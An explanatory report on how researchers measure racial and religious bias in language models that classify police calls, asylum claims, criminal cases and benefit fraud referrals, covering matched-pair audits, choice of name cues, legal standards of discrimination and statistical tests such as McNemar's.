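# Racial and religious bias in language models that classify legal and administrative cases: how it is measured, what has been found, and what reduces it

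## What do these models decide about people, and what counts as bias?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. It can answer a question by continuing it, so people can use the same model to assess a police report, an emergency call or an asylum interview without special software. Courts, police forces, prosecutors and public agencies are testing these models on texts about people, and some agencies already use them in daily work. The models may treat people differently by race or religion where the task gives no reason to. Researchers test for this in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

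### Labels, scores and summaries

The simplest task is to pick a label from a fixed list. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the priority levels that dispatchers in American 911 centres assign to calls. Their prompt defines five levels, from OMEGA (no officer needs to come) to ECHO (a specific immediate danger that requires specialised staff). The call transcript follows, with an instruction to answer with one level only. Practitioners call this zero-shot use, meaning that the model gets instructions and the case but no training on examples of the task.

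An agency can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples, such as several thousand old calls and the level a dispatcher chose for each, until its answers resemble the dispatchers' choices. Guey and colleagues point out that researchers have documented racial and socioeconomic bias in the process that produces dispatch records, so a model trained on those records may repeat it. A zero-shot model isn't fine-tuned on them, but it is still exposed to the prejudices in the general text it learned from.

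Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, as documenting AI-assisted triage of non-emergency calls in working call centres, though the AI may not be a language model. For emergency police calls, they cite only systems that researchers have proposed and evaluated, so their opening claim that language models are rapidly entering emergency triage goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

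A model can also give a number, such as a probability, a sum of money or a rating. US courts have for years consulted risk scores such as COMPAS, but COMPAS is a conventional statistical tool, not a language model. In *What's in a Name?*, an experiment that involved no public agency, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked language models for numbers, such as the salary to offer a named job applicant or the probability that a named candidate would win an election. They wanted numbers because a yes-or-no answer can hide differences in treatment. A model might suggest paying one applicant $2,000 less than another and still recommend hiring both, and an audit that recorded only the recommendations would not detect the difference.

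Writing a summary leaves the decision with an official but changes what the official reads. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool that condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for caseworkers. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation provides little evidence about bias. It reports that outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups of caseworkers, and that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic fully.

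After the pilot, the tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by a Home Office minister (Norris, 2026). Norris says that caseworkers must still read all the evidence themselves and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, but does not mention specialists vetting each summary, as they did in the pilot. Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, says that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool and has refused to disclose its prompt. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot test the tool as caseworkers use it.

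Summaries are also harder to audit than labels or scores because someone has to decide which differences between two summaries matter, rather than just check whether they match. A summary can contain only true statements and still damage a claim by leaving out one sentence about a beating.

### Three measures of bias

Suppose an auditor takes a case file, the base text, and makes two copies that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name or the mention of a headscarf. The two copies are a matched pair. The auditor runs both through the model, subtracts one output from the other, and averages over all the pairs:

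counterfactual gap = (1/n) × Σ [ Y(text i, cue A) − Y(text i, cue B) ]

Here n is the number of pairs and Y is the output, either a score or a label turned into a number (1 for "flagged", 0 for "not flagged"). Guey and colleagues call this measure "bias delta". They number the five priority levels from 1 to 5, so a delta of +0.5 means the cue raised the police response by half a level on average.

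The sign of the gap shows the direction of the effect, but keeping it lets opposite changes cancel out. If a cue moves ten calls up a level and ten others down, the gap is zero even though twenty calls changed. The flip rate, the share of matched pairs whose output changes at all, counts changes in both directions.

Group disparity needs no edited texts. It compares what happens to two groups on real cases:

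group disparity = P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B)

P(flagged | group A) is the share of group A's cases that the model flags. Cases from different groups may differ not only in race or religion but also in things such as the charges, the neighbourhood or the thoroughness of the police paperwork, and group disparity combines the effects of all these differences.

Error-rate disparity compares how often the model is wrong about each group. It requires a known correct answer for every case. A model can flag someone it should have left alone or miss someone it should have flagged, so there are two versions:

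false-positive disparity = P(flagged | flag unwarranted, group A) − P(flagged | flag unwarranted, group B)

false-negative disparity = P(not flagged | flag warranted, group A) − P(not flagged | flag warranted, group B)

These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A model reads 2,000 case files, 1,000 from each of two groups, and flags people as likely to commit a new offence within a year. An auditor swaps the names in every file and no output changes, so the counterfactual gap and the flip rate are both zero. Yet the model flags 40% of group A and 25% of group B, a group disparity of 15 percentage points, because it relies on prior arrests and more people in group A have them.

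Whether there is an error-rate disparity depends on who goes on to offend, which neither of those results shows. The table gives two possibilities, both consistent with everything so far. In the first, 200 people in each group commit a new offence. In the second, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B do.

| | Group A | Group B | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, in both versions | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | +15 points |
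| Version 1: wrongly flagged | 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | +15 points |
| Version 1: wrongly missed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | −15 points |
| Version 2: wrongly flagged | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0 |
| Version 2: wrongly missed | 60 of 400 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0 |

In version 1, a law-abiding member of group A is twice as likely to be falsely flagged as a law-abiding member of group B. In version 2, the model makes mistakes equally often for both groups. The name swap detects no bias in either version.

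Whether version 2 clears the model depends on where the "correct answers" come from. Nobody observes every offence, so the records usually contain new arrests instead. If police patrol group A's streets more heavily, they will arrest its members more often for the same conduct. That would distort both the arrests the model uses as input and the arrests the auditor checks it against, which could make the error rates equal.

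A model can also treat names differently even when the groups' average scores match. It might add five points to the risk score of anyone with a name common in group A, while group A's real cases happen to be milder by about the same amount. Only the matched pairs would then show the effect of the name.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. The standard example is a rule that explicitly mentions race. The Fourteenth Amendment generally prohibits government bodies from discriminating in this way, and federal and state statutes prohibit most private decision-makers from doing so. Disparate impact occurs when a neutrally worded rule burdens one group more than others without a sound justification. In *Griggs v.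 Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that promoted only workers with a high-school diploma. The rule shut out a larger share of Black workers than of white ones, and the company could not show that the work called for a diploma.

Some statutes prohibit disparate impact in areas such as employment, credit and housing, but the Constitution generally does not. A statistical difference alone does not settle a claim. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the challenger generally has to show that a specific policy caused a significant adverse effect on a particular group. If the policy has a legitimate aim, the challenger must also show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve it.

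Salinas and colleagues found less favourable outputs for names associated with Black people and women, but they argue that a name-swap audit like theirs does not fit neatly under either disparate treatment or disparate impact. A name correlates strongly with race but is not race, so an effect of names does not directly establish disparate treatment, though they note that some legal scholars reject this conclusion on normative grounds. The effect may indicate disparate impact, but establishing that conclusively would require examining whether the difference is justified, and the answer will vary with the setting.

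Their argument seems right for names but weaker for explicit cues. In Guey and colleagues' race scenarios, a caller describes the suspect as a Black man in one version and gives no racial description in the other. A difference between the model's outputs for the two versions comes from stated race rather than a proxy such as a name. Intention is still missing, though, and it is unclear whose intention would count when an agency writes the prompt and a vendor supplies the model.

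Matched pairs are also inadequate for measuring disparate impact because they test a model on constructed cases, whereas a disparate-impact claim concerns real people who went through a real procedure. The arrest-based model in the example would pass a name-swap audit, but a plaintiff would begin with a figure like its 15-point disparity between groups.

Federal enforcement against disparate impact has shrunk sharply since an executive order in April 2025 told agencies to make it a low priority. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin (but not religion) in federally funded programmes. Several other departments followed in 2026, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped the standard for lending, as Bloomberg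 Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported. Private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI because the Supreme Court's *Sandoval* decision barred such suits, according to National Law Review.

The standard still applies elsewhere. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules, which would leave the question to the courts. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Justice Department's rule also still accepts figures on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination.

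### When different answers are correct

In some legal tasks, the correct output can differ between groups. Religious persecution is a ground for asylum in the United States, so a claimant's religion can help decide the case. Changing "Protestant" to "Catholic" in such a claim may change its merits, and a model whose output never changed would fail to apply the law. An auditor therefore has to decide what the counterfactual gap should be before measuring it. For an asylum claim based on religion, the gap often should not be zero. For a 911 call, Guey and colleagues prompt the model to consider only the incident, so the gap should be zero for any cue that has no bearing on the incident.

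In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and judged that 32 of them treat any difference between groups as a fault. They built eight benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, to test whether a model can tell when to distinguish between groups. The right answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups the same in the other half. Four of the benchmarks ask about facts and four about values that the researchers state openly, for example that an assumption does more harm if it matches a stereotype.

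The asylum benchmark is one of the four factual benchmarks. A typical question is whether Catholics or Protestants could more reasonably have argued for asylum because of persecution in Mexico in 2014, or whether neither could. The expected answer is Protestants. When the same question is about Christians and Buddhists in Cambodia, the expected answer is "neither".

Wang and colleagues derived the answers from Religious Minorities at Risk, a dataset that rates 36 forms of government discrimination against each minority from 0 to 2. They count a group as able to argue for asylum if at least two forms are rated 2. A group does not qualify if it is the country's majority religion or if no form is rated 2.

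This is a rough stand-in for asylum law. The legal definition that Wang and colleagues quote refers to serious threats or harm, while the 36 forms range from a refusal to protect minorities against violence to limits on public religious festivals. Two top ratings could come from milder forms, so a model that answers "neither" may be applying a stricter standard of persecution rather than overlooking religion.

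Two measures summarise the results. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, out of the 1,000 where it should. Let W be the number on which it singles out a group, out of the 1,000 where it should not.

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

DiffAware (difference awareness) is the share of real differences between groups that the model correctly identifies. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) penalises models that differentiate between groups when there is no real difference. Random guessing scores one third on both. A model that always answered "neither" would score 0 on DiffAware, although it would score perfectly on any test that rewards equal answers. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was a real difference, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

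Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. The two that did best on established fairness tests, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models, as judged by a general knowledge exam, scored higher on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. Newer models may well score differently, but these results still show that a model can look almost perfectly fair on one kind of test and mediocre on the other.

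Telling models to be fair mostly made their answers worse. Wang and colleagues tried four published debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after such a prompt, answer that neither sex was. The exception was the asylum questions, where Wang and colleagues suspect the prompts made models more likely to grant a claim to one group instead of denying it to both. Prompts that asked for more attention to group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models then also treated groups differently when they should not have.

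## How does an audit isolate the effect of race or religion?

The matched-pair audit comes from experiments on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took real résumés from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and moved each to the other city by changing its schools and employers. They graded the résumés as stronger or weaker before giving them names. They sent most employers two résumés of each grade, and randomly gave one in each pair a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

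Because chance decided which résumé got which name, differences between the résumés average out. They do so only over many résumés, though, since an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A language model can get both versions of a text as separate queries and answer each without seeing the other, so an auditor can compare the same text with itself. The design carries over in six steps:

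1. Choose the base texts. Police reports, call transcripts or benefit files take the place of résumés.
2. Choose the identity cues, such as two lists of names.
3. Build the matched pairs. Each cue goes in the same place in the same text, and someone checks that nothing else has changed.
4. Fix the prompt. Both versions get the same instructions, model version and settings.
5. Collect the outputs. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models on Chinese criminal cases, uses a separate query for each version so that the model cannot compare them.
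6. Compare the outputs by calculating the counterfactual gap, the flip rate or both.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) is a medical audit that applied steps 3 to 5 strictly. Young and Matthews changed only the line that introduces the patient, which said "a 38-year-old Black woman" in one condition and gave just a name and an age in another. Because models choose their words partly at random, they also gave both versions the same seed, the number that starts the random process, where the software allowed it.

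### Names, labels, dress and dialect

An explicit label, such as "a Black man", is the least ambiguous cue, but developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Salinas and colleagues used names partly because GPT-4, when told a person's race, often refused to answer or gave an answer that largely ignored the rest of the prompt. A model could therefore pass an audit that uses labels and still show bias when a name signals race.

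Real files contain racial labels and less obvious cues. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines race-blind charging, in which prosecutors read files with race redacted. Its instructions for a model that looks for missed redactions cover racial labels and shorthand, nationality, language and slurs, and include "black hoodie" as an example of a phrase that does not indicate race. An auditor who reuses a real file needs a similar list, because changing a suspect's name to Greg may leave other cues in place, such as a note that he spoke Haitian Creole to the arresting officer.

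Dress can signal religion in a witness description, but a headscarf also suggests that the person is probably a woman and observant, and it hides her hair, which matters if police have to find her. If the other version of the description mentions no clothing, the two also differ in how much detail they give. Mentioning a baseball cap there would at least keep the amount of detail equal.

To change the dialect, an auditor has to rewrite the text itself, which creates more chances for error. The rewrite also changes how formal the text sounds, so a difference in output may not be due to race.

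### How researchers choose and check names

Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find out who has a name and a survey to find out what people assume about someone who has it. They picked names that were much more frequent in one group than the other in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records, because many of the people they asked didn't see them that way.

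Much larger name records are now available. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) compiles 136,000 first names from the voter files of six Southern states, where more than 90% of voters state their race. For each name, it gives P(race | name), the share of people with that name who belong to each group. The data exclude people who aren't registered to vote and severely underrepresent Hispanic and Asian Americans. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) uses mortgage applications instead because they cover more of the country, but mortgage applicants aren't representative of the country's population either.

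Choosing the names most distinctive of each racial group can produce lists that also differ in religion and in how foreign the names sound. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 most distinctive names per group from each of three sources. Their list of white men's names from the voter files includes Avrohom, Binyomin and Yitzchok, and the list of Black men's names includes Mamadou and Ibrahima. Another source contributes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad as names of Black men. Averaging over 50 names reduces the effect of these differences but doesn't remove it.

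Auditors can use surveys to find better-matched names. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of them. The characteristic ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Salinas and colleagues took 40 first names whose race survey respondents identified most consistently, added the surnames Washington and Becker, and left out Denzel Washington because it is an actor's name.

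Many researchers have chosen names less carefully. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 audits that used names to signal race to people. Only 17.5% had tested how people perceived the names, and 37.5% had reused Bertrand and Mullainathan's names or another well-known list.

The most persistent complication is that names signal class as well as race. In New York birth records, Gaddis found that about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, and the same was true of children named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris' mothers. An audit can use names like Jabari to remove the class difference, but people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if it is one that educated Black mothers favour.

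Bertrand and Mullainathan doubted that class explained their result because, within each group of names, those more common among children of better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. This test is weak because each group had only about nine names and because it used the mothers' actual education rather than what employers assumed. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked Americans about their assumptions directly and found that they assumed people with Black and Hispanic names were less educated and poorer than people with white names. When told the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with white names, though the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

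Names can also suggest that someone is a foreigner. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* by Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), respondents were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was white. Citizenship can decide benefits and immigration cases, so the base text should state it rather than leave the model to infer it from the name.

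An audit that uses names to signal race also has to control for age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models which of two first names fitted a sentence better. The gender, age and popularity of the names influenced the choice more than race did.

Names also differ in how many tokens a model splits them into, which isn't a factor with human readers. Tokens are the whole words or fragments that a model processes, and a common name may be one token while a rare name is several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) argues that auditors should establish that names are comparable in this way before interpreting any difference in results. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens had little effect on their models' choices, so it may not matter much in practice.

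If an audit uses only one name per group, the effect it finds may be larger or smaller depending on the name. Using several reduces this problem. In *Does Jamal Receive a Harsher Sentence Than James*, people acting as judges recommended longer sentences for Black inmates with more stereotypically Black names, even after accounting for the charges and criminal history. Young and Matthews used two names per group for some cases and ten for others.

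A name such as Lakisha suggests more than race. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to attribute a difference in outcomes to race alone. An agency that wants to know whether real applicants called Lakisha will fare worse can still use the name, because it will suggest the same things in the agency's files.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Most audits use one kind of cue and treat the result as the model's response to race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one kind of cue is enough to support that conclusion. The study used requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the user's race should make no difference. It signalled race through first names, explicit labels, African American English, or earlier conversations between a model and a real person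 of that race. It used 14.8 million prompts in total with three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues produced opposite results about which group did better, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. For each combination, Tonneau and colleagues used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with this reference in 32.4% of cases. The majority may be wrong, so this figure measures disagreement rather than error.

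They also measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each prompt, compared with no cue. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 under the same kind of cue, while the shifts for the same group correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds of cue. The models were therefore responding mainly to the form of the cue, and much less to the group it stood for. Shifts from the three lists of names correlated at 0.99, but this is little evidence of how well the names signal race, because shifts for Black and white names also correlated at 0.99. Most of the shift probably came from adding any name at all.

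Part of the explanation is that the models often did not infer the user's race from the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 correctly identified over 99% of users explicitly labelled as Black, and OLMo identified 65%. When the cue was a Black name, Llama guessed correctly 5% to 11% of the time and GPT-5.2 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names. When the cue was earlier conversations, no model reached 2%. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly worried that employers might not notice a name or recognise it as Black. An audit that finds no effect of names may have tested a model that did not register race, although a model's stated guess is imperfect evidence of what influences its answers.

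The cues also change other features of the prompts. For example, African American English lowered their reading level, and earlier conversations raised it. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers varied more with dialect than the other models' answers did.

These results are a good reason to distrust a single-cue audit that reports a small gap in one direction, but they are weaker evidence that a large gap would reverse with a different cue. With up to a million prompts per cue and task, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and names and earlier conversations mostly produced nearly equal results across groups. The cues also described the person asking for advice, whereas in a police report or a fraud referral the model reads about someone else. Still, it takes little extra work to follow Tonneau and colleagues' recommendation to use several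 realistic cues, check what else each one changes, and report the result for each cue separately.

### The baseline and the person who carries the cue

Guey and colleagues use a call that doesn't mention race as their baseline. Real calls also vary in whether they mention race, but the version with a Black suspect contains more description, and a model might give higher priority to any call with a fuller description. Comparing "a Black man" with "a white man" keeps the amount of description equal, but it can't show whether the model treats one group worse than an unlabelled person or the other group better. Running all three versions addresses both problems but takes 50% more queries than running two.

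For some models, leaving out the racial cue is close to giving a white one, so it isn't neutral. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue, Llama and OLMo predicted that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 usually returned "Unknown".

The auditor also has to decide whose identity to change. A file may name a suspect, a victim and a witness. If only the suspect's name changes, the suspect and victim may seem to share a group in one version but not in the other. To separate the effect of the suspect's group from the effect of sharing a group with the victim, the auditor has to test all four combinations of suspect and victim across the two groups. The auditor can also change the apparent identity of the person who wrote or spoke the text, which is usually the only option when testing dialect.

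### Real or invented, clear or ambiguous

Real files contain the odd details and gaps that a model will have to process in use, but they are confidential and full of cues to race or religion that remain after editing. Invented texts are easy to control. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) swapped the names of politicians, parties, companies and news sources in both real sentences and sentences written by GPT-5.1, then scored how favourably models treated each name. For the base version of Llama-3-70B, scores from the real and invented sentences correlated at 0.88 to 0.98.

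That is encouraging, but they did not test race, and GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove confounding details. A high correlation shows only that the two kinds of text rank names similarly, not that the effects are equally large. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), criminal-justice scenarios based on real COMPAS records had higher flip rates than invented ones, which hints that the effects differ in size. But the rate for the COMPAS-based scenarios comes from GPT-5.2 alone and the rate for the invented ones from eleven models together, so the difference may be due to the models.

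If a model writes the texts, the identity cue should be added last. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on hiring, generates a neutral candidate before adding the cue, which keeps the qualifications separate from the group. It warns that a model adding the cue could still bring in stereotypes. A person should therefore read a sample of the pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, a human reviewer checked 100 machine-made edits that another model had already approved and found that six had changed the correct answer.

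An audit can use cases whose facts are clear or ambiguous. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote sentences with only one correct label, so any change in the label after a swap is a mistake. But a model may label every clear case correctly, and the audit then gives no evidence of how it would decide ambiguous ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of employers had a similar limit, because 83% of the advertisements led to no callback for any applicant and so gave no evidence of how those employers viewed the names.

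*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) has a useful method for finding ambiguous cases, although it is not about race. It selects "close calls", which are requests that a model approves in 25% to 75% of repeated decisions. A racial or religious gap is easier to detect in these cases, but it will usually be larger than the gap across an ordinary caseload. A close call for one model may also be an easy case for another, which makes the models harder to compare.

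### Yes or no, a score, or a ranking

A yes-or-no answer is less sensitive than a score, but it is often what an agency would act on, and some small shifts in a score would never change a decision. Making the model choose between two people exposes differences in how it treats them, but the order of the options also affects its choice. In Bhetwal and colleagues' test, the odds favoured whichever name came first by between 2.5 and 22 to 1, far more than any effect of race. They randomised the order, which is necessary in any test that uses this format. Rating people and ranking them can also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

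Having a model fill in a name does not directly test how it decides cases. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes a model's associations from their effect on its decisions. A model that links a surname to an elite university has shown an association with status, which may or may not affect its decisions.

### A matched pair from a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to screen fraud referrals. The prompt asks whether the office should open an investigation and allows only YES or NO. Here is an invented referral in its first version:

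> Darnell Washington, 34, a US citizen, receives housing support as the only adult at his address. On 9 March a neighbour reported that a second man had been living there since January. Mr Washington says that his brother stayed for three weeks in February while looking for work. He did not report the stay. Claimants must report any adult who stays for more than 28 days.

The second version is identical except for the name:

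> Greg Becker, 34, a US citizen, receives housing support as the only adult at his address. On 9 March a neighbour reported that a second man had been living there since January. Mr Becker says his brother stayed for three weeks in February while looking for work. Mr Becker did not report the stay. Claimants must report any adult who stays for more than 28 days.

The case is ambiguous because the neighbour and the claimant disagree about the length of the stay. The text gives the claimant's age and citizenship so the model doesn't have to infer them from the name. The model may still assume that the brother belongs to the same group as the claimant, so the name can act as a cue about both people. If the model answers YES in 60 of 100 runs for Washington and 52 of 100 for Becker, the gap for this pair is +0.08. The auditor would then repeat the comparison with other names and other referrals.

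Now suppose the auditor wants to test religion and changes one sentence of the first version:

> Mr Washington says that his brother stayed for the whole of Ramadan while looking for work.

This pair is faulty because Ramadan lasts 29 or 30 days, so by his own account the claimant has now broken the 28-day rule. A model that recommends more investigations is applying the rule correctly. A sound pair would keep the three weeks in both versions and have the brothers attend the same mosque in one and the same church in the other.

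A different fault arises if the auditor asks a model to write one referral about a Black claimant and another about a white claimant:

> Darnell Washington, 34, receives housing support as the only adult at his address. A neighbour reported a second man living there. The office recovered an overpayment from Mr Washington in 2023.

> Greg Becker, 34, receives housing support as the only adult at his address. A neighbour reported that Mr Becker has bought a new car.

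If two referrals differ both in the person's race or religion and in whether they mention an earlier overpayment, any difference in the model's answers could come from the overpayment. Adding more referrals won't help if the person writing them keeps giving one group worse histories. Using real files from each group has the same flaw, because the files may also differ in other ways, so the comparison measures the overall disparity between groups rather than the effect of race or religion alone.

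### Legal and administrative test sets

Each of Wang and colleagues' asylum questions names both groups, so the questions are not matched pairs.

| Test set | Task | Base texts | Identity cue | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guey and colleagues | Prioritise a police call | Emergency call transcripts | Race of the suspect, stated or absent | One of five priority levels |
| *LLMs on Trial* (JudiFair) | Judge a criminal case | Facts of Chinese cases | Changed sentences about the facts or the parties | Criminal sentence |
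| *When Names Change Verdicts* | Decide a criminal-justice question | Invented scenarios, and others based on COMPAS records | Name and race | Decision |
| Wang and colleagues | Say which group could argue for asylum | Questions based on a dataset of religious discrimination | Stated religion | One of two groups, or neither |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Tell a user whether someone's conduct is illegal | 197 scenarios combined with US cities | Name, label, dialect or earlier conversation | Yes or no |

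## How can a real disparity be told apart from noise?

Suppose the benefits office runs 400 case files through its model, each once under the name Darnell Washington and once under the name Greg Becker. For each version the model either recommends an investigation or doesn't. Here are the invented results:

| | Becker: investigate | Becker: don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: investigate | 102 | 30 | 132 |
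| Washington: don't | 18 | 250 | 268 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The recommendation changes with the name in 48 of the 400 files, a flip rate of 12%. In 30 of those 48, the model recommends an investigation only when the claimant is named Washington, and in 18 only when the claimant is named Becker. The counterfactual gap is therefore (30 − 18)/400, or 3 percentage points against the claimant with the Black-associated name. A different set of 400 files would have given a somewhat different gap, so the auditor has to calculate how likely a gap this large would be by chance.

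### Comparing each file with itself

Score each file +1 if the model would investigate only Washington, −1 if only Becker, and 0 if the name makes no difference. The average score is the gap. The variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

variance = 48/400 − 0.03² = 0.119

standard error = √(0.119/400) = 0.0173, or 1.73 points

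95% interval = 3 ± 1.96 × 1.73 = −0.4 to 6.4 points

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate like this typically falls from the true gap. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true gap. This interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 6 points, which would be serious.

McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of 30 to 18 would be if the model favoured neither name. Each changed file would then be like a coin toss:

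McNemar statistic = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0

The p-value is about 0.08, which means that a model with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven in about 8% of audits. It is not the probability that the model is fair. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

The test has several versions that can disagree on small samples. Here, the "exact" version gives a p-value of 0.11 and the "mid-p" version gives 0.085. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. They advise against the exact version because it too often misses real differences. The mid-p version was almost as sensitive as the standard one, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%.

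McNemar's test doesn't use the 352 unchanged files, but they do affect the size of the gap. If the same 48 changes had come from 4,000 files, the statistic would still be 3.0, but the gap would be only 0.3 points.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would compare 33% of Washingtons with 30% of Beckers as if they came from separate piles of files. The standard error would rise to 3.3 points, and the auditor would need about 3.6 times as many files to get the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why when discussing two models that answer the same questions, and the same formula applies to two versions of a file:

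Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two versions of a case tend to get the same answer, as when a serious case is judged serious under either name. Pairing the versions removes this shared variation.

Pairing also prevents false gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and reworded the instructions in a side test. One rewording seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named job applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when they compared the groups on the same applications. Their schedule had happened to give the Black names weaker applications, whose ratings averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names.

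### Why the size of a change says nothing about its direction

Some audits report the mean absolute difference, which averages the size of each difference and ignores its direction. For yes-or-no answers, this is the flip rate, which would still be 12% if the 48 changes had been split 24 in each direction.

When a model gives scores that vary between runs, the mean absolute difference between two versions of a file is above zero even if the name has no effect. Suppose the scores range from 0 to 100, and repeated runs of one file have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, and the mean absolute difference is about 4.5 points. Testing more files makes the estimate of this mean more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

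Taking the absolute value after averaging causes a milder form of the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, changes one detail of a respondent's profile and divides the average change in the answers by its standard deviation. With 100 respondents and no real effect, the absolute value of this measure would average about 0.09. This value falls as the sample grows, but an auditor could mistake 0.09 for a small bias when it is only noise.

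### How much would change anyway?

The most basic check on a flip rate is to run the same text twice. If the auditor reruns all 400 Washington versions and 32 recommendations change, the noise floor is 8%, and most of the 12% flip rate could come from the same randomness. This noise does not bias the gap in either direction, but it widens the interval around it.

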